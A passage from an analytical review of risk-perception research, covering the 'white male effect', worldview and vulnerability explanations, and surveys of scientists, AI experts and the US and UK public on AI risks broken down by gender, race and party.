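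But controlling for worldview barely changed the racial gap on abortion, where the coefficient went from 0.16 to 0.17. The researchers suggest this is because Black respondents who favored radical equality still tended to hold traditional views of the family. They rightly call this explanation conjectural, since they found it after seeing the result.

In the Cultural Cognition Project's 2012 survey, white men were more worried than others that high business taxes might harm society. White hierarchical individualist men again produced the difference. In new data from April and May 2013, such men were less worried than everyone else about climate change and private gun ownership. They were more worried about gun restrictions, environmental and other government regulations, the decriminalization of marijuana, and privately owned drones.

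Low concern is therefore not a general trait of these men. It is less clear how far the data support identity-protective cognition in particular. Gelman objects to such questions because someone who opposes gun control might call it a serious risk just to express that opposition. The drone result is harder to dismiss as a policy opinion, but the theory gives no obvious reason why drones should threaten the status of hierarchical men. The comparison also grouped everyone else together, so it can't show whether women with the same worldview were equally worried.

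Both groups agreed about some hazards, rating genetically modified food as fairly risky and childhood vaccines as safe. Worldview seems to matter only once a hazard becomes associated with one side of a cultural dispute, so the theory needs a way to identify those hazards in advance.

### Feeling vulnerable or mistreated

Satterfield and colleagues tested whether people see more danger when they feel less secure, using data from 1,192 respondents to the national survey of 1997–98. They built a vulnerability index from six questions about discrimination, whether one's world is falling apart, benefits from economic growth, control over health risks, personal health and the quality of available medical care. They built a second index, of environmental injustice, from four statements such as "I think hazardous facilities are more common in minority communities."

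About half of nonwhite men and women said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 18% of white men and 21% of white women. People who felt this way rated all 19 hazards in the survey as riskier than other respondents did. The difference was largest for environmental hazards such as stored nuclear waste and lead, and small for familiar or voluntary ones such as motor vehicles.

With only gender and race in the model, the coefficients were 0.28 for being a woman and 0.22 for being nonwhite. Adding the two indices lowered the race coefficient to 0.10 but the gender coefficient only to 0.24. Also controlling for education, income, age, politics and churchgoing hardly changed either number.

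Vulnerability explains about half of the racial gap in this survey and little of the gender gap. Worldview showed a similar pattern in the 2004 survey. Neither explains much of why women see more risk than men of the same race. Kahan and colleagues rejected vulnerability as an explanation because gender and race still predicted perceived risk after Satterfield's controls. By that standard, worldview is also an inadequate explanation, at least for gender.

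Satterfield and colleagues also found that, among respondents who scored in the top third on both indices, white men gave ratings much like those of women and nonwhite men. This is a fairer comparison than the last model in the 2005 draft, because everyone in it reports similar feelings of vulnerability and injustice. But it included only 34 white men, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

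It is also unclear whether people perceive more risk because they feel vulnerable, or feel vulnerable because they perceive more risk. One item in the index, "I have very little control over risks to my health," is close to a statement of perceived risk. Beliefs about injustice raise the same problem, since anyone who wants the government to keep hazardous facilities out of minority neighborhoods presumably thinks those facilities are dangerous.

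The two accounts may partly measure the same thing. Kahan's hierarchy scale includes the statement "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society," and people who agree with it score as more egalitarian. A Black respondent who agrees might be reporting experience rather than a view of how society ought to work. Some of the racial gap that Kahan and colleagues attribute to worldview could therefore come from discrimination. Separating the effects of worldview and discrimination would require a model that includes both. The 1997–98 survey also asked about worldviews, but Satterfield and colleagues left them out of their regressions.

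Feeling vulnerable is also different from living near a hazard, which did not close the gap in Marshall's survey of Cancer Alley.

### Sweden

If inequality causes the gaps, they should be smaller in more equal countries. Olofsson and Rashid (2011), in *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception*, tested this with a national survey of 1,472 people in Sweden in the winter of 2005. They chose Sweden because men and women there are more equal than in the United States. Men and women did not differ significantly in perceived risk, but people with foreign backgrounds perceived more risk than native Swedes. Olofsson and Rashid attribute this to the discrimination and inequality that immigrants face, and they propose replacing the term "white male effect" with "societal inequality effect."

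A small sample probably doesn't explain the missing gender gap. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, a survey this large would usually detect a gap of 0.15 standard deviations, and the gap among white Americans in the 2004 survey was about three times that. The finding also makes it harder to argue that biology causes American women to give higher ratings, because biology should have the same effect in Sweden.

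It is unclear whether equality explains the Swedish result, because Sweden differs from the United States in many ways and researchers can't tell from one country which of them matters. Greater equality also doesn't obviously explain why Bulgaria has almost no gender gap. Cultural theory could also explain the Swedish result if few Swedes hold the hierarchical views that divide American men and women. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to measure both worldview and equality in many countries.

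### Trust

Researchers have done less direct testing of trust than of worldview or vulnerability, and the evidence conflicts. The 246 least worried white men in the 1992–93 survey trusted nuclear engineers, government and industry more than other people did. In the 1997–98 survey, the corresponding group of white men was more likely than others to reject the idea that people in authority tend to abuse their power (30% against 18%) and to think the benefits of science and technology outweigh the risks (69% against 54%). But white men as a whole had only qualified trust in the institutions that manage risks.

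Cultural theory suggests one way to reconcile these findings. It predicts that a hierarchical worldview leads people to defend experts and officials, and that an individualist one leads them to resent regulators. A hierarchical individualist might then trust the engineers who run a reactor but not the agency that inspects it. A survey question about "government and industry" together would miss this difference.

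Neither Satterfield's regressions nor those in the 2005 draft included a measure of trust, so they can't show how much of either gap controlling for trust would remove. Even if it removed much of a gap, trust could be a result of low perceived risk as easily as a cause of it.

### Problems with measuring worldview

Critics have raised several problems with the worldview scales, and some are more serious than others.

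Worldview explains only a modest share of the differences between people. In the 2004 survey, adding the worldview scales raised the share of variation explained from 21% to 27% for environmental risks and from 18% to 21% for abortion. Kahan and colleagues describe the environmental gain as an increase of nearly 30%, which is correct relative to the initial 21% but makes a gain of six percentage points sound larger. However, an average of three survey answers contains a lot of noise that no predictor could explain, and hierarchy had the largest coefficient in the environmental model.

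The scales did best on guns, where the share explained rose from 27% to 40%. But guns are also where the scales overlap most with the risk questions. The measure of perceived gun risk included the statement "I favor stronger gun control laws," which is a policy opinion. The individualism scale covers whether government interferes too much. Someone who dislikes regulation will give matching answers to both, whatever they believe about gun accidents. Overlap is less of a problem for environmental risk, because Kahan's scales mention neither technology nor the environment, whereas Dake's older egalitarianism questions mentioned technological growth and the misuse of scientific knowledge.

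The hierarchy scale has a different flaw for research on race and gender. Some of its items are about race and gender, such as whether the women's rights movement has gone too far, whether white people now face as much discrimination as Black people, and whether society has become "too soft and feminine." Race and gender affect how people answer such questions, so scores on the scale are bound to reflect some of the differences between racial and gender groups, including differences that have little to do with a general view of society.

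The scales may also be too American. Douglas herself remarked on their "American feel," and Kahan accepts that his questions would probably work poorly in translation. He argues that testing the theory requires different questions in different countries, because a Swede or a Brazilian may understand a statement about welfare cheats differently from an American. Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, wrote new questions for the United Kingdom and tested them on 1,533 people. The resulting scales predicted perceived risk broadly in line with the theory.

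Results from South Korea are less encouraging. In *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024) gave the same 12 statements to 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. In Seoul, people's answers to the hierarchy statements were inconsistent with one another, and worldview predicted environmental concern less strongly than in Arkansas. The statements came from another research group, which measures four worldviews separately, so the study didn't test Kahan's two scales. But the results suggest that researchers can't assume hierarchy means the same thing everywhere.

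A more basic problem is that nearly all this evidence is correlational. An experiment on nanotechnology comes closest to showing a cause. Kahan's group gave some of about 1,850 Americans balanced information on the technology's risks and benefits and gave the others none. Most had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology beforehand. The researchers estimated that without information, 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. With information, 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought so. Because the researchers assigned the information at random, it must have caused the split. But they couldn't assign worldviews, so some other difference between the groups may have determined how each reacted.

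In an experiment with 594 people, Lord tried to make some of them more egalitarian by reminding them of their own mortality and exposing them to egalitarian ideas. Their worldview scores and risk ratings were no different from those of the other participants. Because the treatment didn't change worldview, the experiment couldn't show whether such a change would alter perceived risk.

In a more radical objection, the anthropologist Steve Rayner suggested that worldviews belong to institutions, and that people take on the outlook of whatever setting they are in. If he is right, a person might judge danger one way at work and another way at home, and in organizations that judge risks, workplace culture would matter more than the backgrounds of the people hired. Kahan doubts Rayner's view, partly because political disputes over risk seem to involve people with stable beliefs. But he knows of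 no one who has tried moving people at random between institutions to see whether their judgments of danger change, which would settle the matter.

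## Surveys of scientists and AI experts

Most people who judge danger in AI work have technical training. Some researchers once suggested that women rate technologies as riskier because they know less science. If so, the gender gap should disappear among scientists. If the gap comes from worldview or trust, it may persist among them.

### Scientists on nuclear and chemical risk

*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997) reports a large mail survey of randomly sampled biologists and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico who belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than women did. Neither scientific training nor attitudes toward nature and technology accounted for the difference.

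Life scientists also saw more risk than physical scientists. The effects of gender and field added together, so women saw more risk than men in the same kind of science. The gender difference was therefore not just a result of more women working in biology.

Scientists' views of nuclear risk also vary with their employer. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists again saw the greatest risk from nuclear energy and waste, and they strongly opposed imposing risks on people without their consent. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state and local government saw more nuclear risk than those who worked for federal organizations, private research laboratories or as business consultants. The survey can't show whether working at a federal laboratory makes people less worried about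 nuclear waste or whether people who were never worried are more likely to work there.

Safety staff also have to judge how much caution a danger calls for, as well as how large it is. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) studied both judgments in 1,737 scientists with advanced degrees. Half worked at four US national laboratories, and half belonged to a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long raised concerns about nuclear safety. Respondents chose among three accounts of how low doses of radiation cause cancer: almost no harm below a threshold, harm in proportion to the dose, or disproportionately large harm at low doses. They then chose the one they thought regulators should assume when setting safety standards.

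Seventy percent of laboratory staff thought the threshold account was the most likely, compared with 48% of the network's members. But the two groups were about equally cautious. Among those with a definite opinion, 53% of laboratory staff and 50% of network members wanted regulators to assume more danger than they themselves believed there was.

Gender did not significantly predict this extra caution after controls for age, field and values, but an egalitarian worldview did. Among scientists who believed in a threshold, each additional point on a seven-point egalitarianism scale raised the odds of choosing the strictest standard by 35%. These findings don't contradict the 1997 result, because they concern the margin of safety people add to their own estimate, not the estimate itself. The gender result is also imprecise, since only 18% of the sample were women. The data are compatible with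 men's odds of choosing the strictest standard being anywhere from less than half of women's to about a quarter higher.

In 1995, Slovic and colleagues compared expert and lay judgments of chemical risks in Canada. Barke and colleagues cite that survey as evidence that experts see risks as smaller and more manageable than the public does, and that experts' judgments, like those of lay people, are associated with their political and social values.

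### Men and women among AI experts

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 US AI experts between August and October 2024 and put many of the same questions to 5,410 members of the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a wide gender gap among the experts.

| View of AI | Expert men | Expert women | Men in the public | Women in the public |
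|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive impact on the US over 20 years | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| Negative impact on the US over 20 years | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
| More likely to benefit them personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
| More likely to harm them personally | 12% | 23% | 41% | 45% |

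Comparing percentage-point gaps between men and women can mislead here, because too few members of the public are optimistic for a 27-point gap to be possible. Nelson's Index of Similarity avoids this problem by measuring how far two groups' answers overlap. For AI's impact on the country, the overlap between men and women is 88% in the public and 72% among experts. The public's overlap is in the same range as Nelson's results for older hazards, but the experts' is much lower.

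Most women experts still didn't expect AI to do more harm than good. Most of the women who were not optimistic expected an equal mix of good and bad. Overall, 36% of women and 19% of men gave that answer.

The gap between men and women also varied by topic. Among experts, 68% of men and 42% of women expected AI to improve school education, and 43% of men and 18% of women expected it to help the environment. Women were much more worried than men about bias, misuse of personal data and inaccurate information. But they were about as worried as men about job losses and the use of AI to impersonate people, so general pessimism doesn't fully explain their answers.

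### What could produce the gap

McClain and colleagues recruited authors and presenters from 21 conferences, and 12% of those eligible took part. No reliable figures exist for the makeup of the AI workforce, so they did not weight the answers, and the results describe only the people who responded. Of these, 74% were men, 66% worked at colleges or universities, and 40% were students. The sample included roughly 210 women, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points.

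A more plausible explanation is that men and women do different work. The conferences ranged from large technical meetings, such as NeurIPS, to smaller ones on fairness and ethics. If women were more likely to study AI's harms, their answers might reflect their subfield more than their gender.

The effect of subfield would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap between men and women. Suppose 65% of technical researchers and 25% of ethics researchers expected a positive impact, regardless of gender. Then the share of women working on ethics would have to be 68 percentage points higher than the share of men. A smaller imbalance could still explain part of the gap, but the published tables don't allow a test of this.

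Employer is a weaker explanation for the gender gap. In the survey, 63% of experts at private companies expected a positive impact, compared with 55% at universities. Even if every man worked at a company and every woman at a university, that difference would produce a gap of only 8 points. Age explains even less, since the share expecting a positive impact ranged only from 54% to 57% across age groups.

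The survey also can't show whether the white male effect exists among AI experts. Half the respondents were Asian and 32% were white, but only 2% were Black and 5% Hispanic, or about 20 and 50 people. McClain and colleagues judged the Black and Hispanic groups too small to report separately and published no comparison by race, so the survey leaves open whether white men in the field differ from Asian men.

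The gap might be wider among experts because they have thought more about AI. Among the public, 12% of men and 19% of women said they weren't sure what AI's impact would be, and many others may have guessed, which would make men's and women's answers look more alike. Women in the field may also have seen more reason for doubt, since they were much less likely than their male colleagues to think AI designers consider women's views.

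### Experts and the public

Experts of both sexes were far more hopeful than the public. Female experts were more likely than men in the public to expect a positive impact (36% against 22%) and about half as likely to be mainly concerned (24% against 46%). Whatever makes experts optimistic affects women too, but female experts still don't share the views of male experts.

Training is only one possible reason AI experts are more optimistic than the public. People who expect AI to do harm may avoid careers in it, and those who build it have more to gain from it. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

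AI experts and the public disagree more about benefits than about specific harms. In Pew's survey, 55% of both groups were highly concerned about biased decisions, and 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information. Job losses were an exception, highly concerning 25% of experts and 56% of the public.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 4,260 researchers from 92 countries who had published AI papers. It compared their answers, collected in summer 2024, with a 2023 survey of the UK public. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Yet the harms both groups chose most often were disinformation, use of data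 without consent, and cybercrime.

People who choose the same harms from a list may still disagree about how dangerous those harms are. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did.

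Experts also gave risk less weight than the public did when judging a development's overall value. The public gave risk about half the weight of benefit, and experts gave it about a third. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's model, the experts had both a lower perceived risk and a lower *b*, the weight a person gives to risk. Giving the public more information might change how much risk they perceive without changing the weight they give it.

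### Gender in other surveys of AI researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues' results on gender fit Pew's, though they are narrower. When asked what worried them most about AI, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias. Almost all researchers thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but women held this view more strongly. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI.

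Evidence from students is less clear. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), 139 students, many of them in computer or data science, rated the risks in scenarios about privacy, bias, security, jobs, misinformation and autonomous weapons. Men's and women's average ratings differed by only 0.06 standard deviations, but with so few students the true gap could be as large as 0.39, which is wider than most gender gaps on older hazards. The students also rated particular risks, while the widest gaps in Pew's survey were about AI's overall effect.

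Many expert surveys include too few women to be informative about gender. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed a sample of AI researchers that included 428 men and 52 women. With those numbers, a gender gap smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations would usually go undetected. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had 71 women among its 272 specialists, but only nine of the 272 worked at companies developing the most advanced AI, where many safety teams are.

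### Expecting benefits and fearing catastrophe

Pew's main questions are about whether AI will do more good than harm. Someone can be optimistic about that and still see a serious chance of disaster. One researcher might think AI will probably cure many diseases but has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Another might be less hopeful, expecting mostly unemployment and misinformation, but see almost no chance of extinction.

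Many AI researchers combine optimism about AI with concern about extreme harm. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people in the fall of 2023 who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked respondents to assign probabilities to possible long-run outcomes of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

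Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. Because experts can see high risks and high benefits together, the gender gap in Pew's results doesn't show whether women experts think catastrophe is more likely than men experts do. The closest question in Pew's survey was whether AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years. Among experts, 20% thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 35% of the public, but McClain and colleagues did not break the answers down by gender.

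In the 2023 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median extinction risk of 10%, while those who had studied in North America or Europe gave 5%. Academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5%, although employer predicted optimism in Pew's survey and perceived nuclear risk among scientists.

The regional difference is hard to interpret because small changes in a question can shift answers by as much. Grace and colleagues asked one random group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. They asked another group how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome. The second scenario is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable, but its median estimate was 10%, against 5% for the first. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion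 can move a median from one round number to the next.

"Region" also has more than one meaning. In the sample for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 49% of researchers came from Asia but 18% lived there. Comparing these researchers by place of study would group many of them differently than comparing them by current workplace. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers working in the UK and the rest of their sample.

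Their own figure on extinction looks much lower, with only 3% of researchers naming existential risk as their greatest worry. They see this as a corrective to AI safety research's attention to long-term dangers, and they object to surveys that treat researchers as able to forecast catastrophe. But the 3% doesn't contradict a median estimate of 5% or 10%, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. They also counted worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment separately. Adding these would raise the total to about 10%, or slightly less if some answers fell into several categories.

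There is very little evidence on whether male and female experts differ in their concern about extinction risk. In one survey, 5% of respondents who believed human-level AI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the survey, report a gender difference for only one specific worry, bias. However, so few people named existential risk that a difference of less than about 1.5 percentage points between men and women would probably have gone undetected.

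*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in May and June 2026 for the probability of several major harms from AI, and planned to ask about benefits in the next round. If the same people answer both sets of questions, researchers could check more directly whether those who expect the most benefit also think disaster less likely.

Low response rates affect all of these surveys. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, as did about 8% of those contacted by O'Donovan and colleagues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a researcher named Mitchell, who ignored an invitation to the 2023 survey and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Data from the first survey in the series, in 2016, support that suspicion. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*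 (2017), respondents had worked in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 years for a random sample of those who didn't reply. Women made up only 5% of respondents (about 22 of 406), compared with 10% of the people who didn't reply.

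## Opinion polls on AI by gender, race, party and country

Surveys of AI experts include too few Black and Hispanic people to test the racial part of the white male effect. Polls of the general public are large enough to test it, at least for broad groups. The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Most of that rise had happened by 2023, but adults under 30 have continued to grow more concerned.

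Pollsters usually ask people how concerned they are about AI, whether it will do more good than harm, or whether it is advancing too fast. They rarely ask how dangerous it is, so their results are only roughly comparable with those of the older surveys, in which people rated health risks.

### Women and men

The gender gap that researchers found for older technologies has reappeared for AI. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) gives these results from a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026:

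| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on society over 20 years | 22% | 11% |
| AI will have a negative effect on society over 20 years | 36% | 43% |
| AI will have a positive effect on them personally | 29% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on them personally | 27% | 33% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |
| AI is advancing at about the right pace | 23% | 14% |
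| They ever use chatbots | 50% | 47% |
| They use chatbots daily | 27% | 20% |

Women were half as likely as men to expect AI to have a positive effect on society, but only somewhat more likely to expect a negative one. On Nelson's Index of Similarity, men's and women's answers about society overlap by 89%, almost the same as in Pew's 2024 survey. Since that survey, the share expecting a negative effect has risen by 4 percentage points among men and 6 among women, although the earlier question asked about the United States and the later one about society.

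To compare this gap with the older ones, we can score a negative answer as −1, an equal mix as 0 and a positive answer as 1, and leave out people who weren't sure. Women's average is then about 0.29 standard deviations below men's, which is near the top of the range that Nelson found for single hazards. The gap is also 0.29 on the question about personal effects.

In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot. By 2026 that gap had closed, but the gap in attitudes remained. Men still use chatbots more often, and more of them have heard a lot about AI (55%, compared with 41% of women).

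Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, found a slightly wider gap between women and men. In it, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. On the full four-point scale of concern, the difference is about 0.36 standard deviations.

Some comparisons make the gender gap look much wider by combining gender with age. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, quoted by The Greek Courier (2026), women aged 18 to 49 gave AI a net rating of −41 (the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one), while men over 50 gave it +2. But voters aged 18 to 34, men and women together, gave it −44, so much of the 43-point difference probably comes from age.

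### The gender gap in Britain

British men and women differ in their views on AI about as much as American men and women do. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Respondents moved a slider between 0 (AI chatbots and similar models will create more harms than benefits) and 100 (they will create more benefits than harms). The average was 56.7, on the side of more benefits.

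Men scored 7.4 points higher than other respondents, nearly all of whom were women, after controls for age, education, politics and regular chatbot use. The standard error of that estimate implies a standard deviation of about 25 points among people who are alike in all those ways, so the gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. Men also had 29% lower odds of agreeing that they were worried about the risks.

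Enock and Margetts call gender the strongest predictor of attitudes after use (regular users scored 19 points higher than other people). That ranking depends partly on units, because people at opposite ends of the 100-point political scale differ by almost 11 points, compared with 7.4 points between men and women. But few people are that far apart politically, and it would take a difference of about 70 points on the political scale to match the gender gap. The true gender gap may be larger than 7.4 points, because if some women avoid chatbots out of distrust, controlling for use removes part of the difference in attitudes.

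The respondents came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. The average attitude in Britain is therefore probably less hopeful than 56.7. The gap between men and women could be more accurate than the average, but only if the panel attracts enthusiasts of both sexes equally.

Worry about AI in general varies a good deal between countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed than in the United States. But a country with little concern could still have a wide gender gap. Britain is too similar to the United States to test whether equality closes that gap. A better test would be to ask people in Sweden and Bulgaria, where men and women judged older hazards almost alike, the same question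 about AI.

### Race

White Americans are not less worried about AI than other Americans. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, used the same Pew survey from February 2026 and found white adults to be the group most likely to expect a negative effect on society:

| Group | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
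| White | 43% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 29% | 18% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 32% | 18% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 24% | 30% | 38% | 8% |

The groups ranked in a similar order when Pew asked how AI would affect them personally. A third of white adults expected a negative effect, compared with 26% of Black and Hispanic adults and 20% of Asian adults. About six in ten or more white, Hispanic and Asian adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, as did more than half of Black adults.

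This is very different from the results for nuclear power in 1992–93, when nonwhite men were about twice as likely as white men to see a high risk. Asian Americans now stand out for their low concern, and Gottfried and colleagues found this even after they accounted for gender, age, income and education. An early sign of this appeared in Palmer's 2003 study, in which Taiwanese American men rated technological risks as low as white men did.

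Some of the difference between white adults and Black or Hispanic adults comes from how many people in each group weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 49% of white adults were negative, compared with 43% of Black adults and 43% of Hispanic adults, which narrows the gaps from 8 and 7 points to about 6. A cautious reading is that white Americans are at least as worried as Black and Hispanic Americans, and clearly more worried than Asian Americans.

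The average for white adults could hide unusually low pessimism among white men if white women were much more pessimistic. Pew reports race and gender separately, but its figures allow a rough check. Suppose that men and women differ only among white people, as Flynn and colleagues thought after their first survey. White adults are roughly three-fifths of the adult population, so a 7-point gender gap in the whole public would require a gap of almost 12 points among them. About 37% of white men and 49% of white women would then expect a negative effect. Even then, white men would be no less negative than Black and Hispanic adults. They could be clearly less negative only if nonwhite men were more pessimistic than nonwhite women, and the 1997–98 survey found, if anything, the opposite.

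White men might stand out more for optimism. By the same reasoning, up to 24% of white men could expect a positive effect, compared with 15% of Black adults and 18% of Hispanic adults. But if the gender gap is equally wide in every group, about 20% of white men expect a positive effect, and so do about the same share of Black men. Pew would need to publish results for race and gender combined, with enough Black and Hispanic men for a reliable estimate, to show which is true.

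### Republicans and Democrats

Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but that the difference had disappeared by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned.

Democrats have since become the more worried party. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans surveyed in February and March 2026 expected AI to have a negative effect. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans.

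The gap between Democrats and Republicans looked widest in the fall. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, the figures were 76% and 54% in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC), according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Some of that change could be due to the different pollsters, since YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC uses a probability panel. Republicans may also have followed President Trump, who has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

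In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the latest figures at 61% and 44%, so the gap opened because liberals became more worried. AI has only recently come to resemble nuclear power and climate change, which also worry the left more than the right.

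AI is still less partisan than those issues in some respects. About eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). Shortly before the midterm elections, 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

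Democrats and Republicans disagree most about AI when the question involves an older dispute, such as those over the environment or the military. They differ over whether the government should give priority to limiting environmental harm from AI and to competing with other countries. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area. Fox News found that 52% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Men were also more comfortable than women, but the gap was 12 points, compared with 25 between the parties. Someone's answer about weapons or data centers may depend more on their views on the military or the environment than on any judgment about AI.

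Party affiliation makes white Americans' pessimism about AI harder to explain. White adults are more likely than others to be Republicans, and Republicans now tend to be less worried, so party alone should make white adults less worried than average.

### Everyday harms, jobs and extinction

The gaps vary with the harm. The March 2026 Quinnipiac poll allows a comparison across several questions put to the same people, although only the 800 with jobs answered the last one:

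| Answer | Men | Women | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 32% | 44% | 28% | 49% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 49% | 61% | 52% | 59% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 59% | 69% | 61% | 70% |
| AI will do more harm than good in health care | 36% | 53% | 42% | 52% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 65% | 74% | 61% | 78% |
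| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will make their own job obsolete | 23% | 39% | 26% | 24% |

Men and women differed most over health care and their own jobs. Half of men thought AI would do more good than harm in health care, compared with 35% of women. The parties differed most in general concern and in their forecasts for the job market, yet Republican and Democratic workers were about equally worried about losing their own jobs. Partisanship seems to affect what people expect for the country more than what they expect for themselves. The sampling error for each group is several percentage points, so the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

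Most people of every background expect some everyday harm from AI, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* that 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that a majority expects AI to put their personal information at risk.

More people also expect job losses. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But in the Quinnipiac poll, only 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs.

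In September 2026, 73% of adults were also concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That figure is for all adults together. As with the experts, a group's pessimism about AI's overall effect doesn't show how much it fears extinction.

Ideology is a better-documented predictor of the fear that AI will end humanity. In YouGov's latest figures, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned about this. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a smaller gap on a more general question, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question did not name AI, so some respondents may have had nuclear weapons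 in mind.

### How wording and "not sure" answers change the results

The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction from AI ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but a person can be concerned about that while thinking it very unlikely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. Just 6% of those voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

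Headlines can exaggerate these answers further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses the word "fear," but The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, describes the answer as a "moderate risk."

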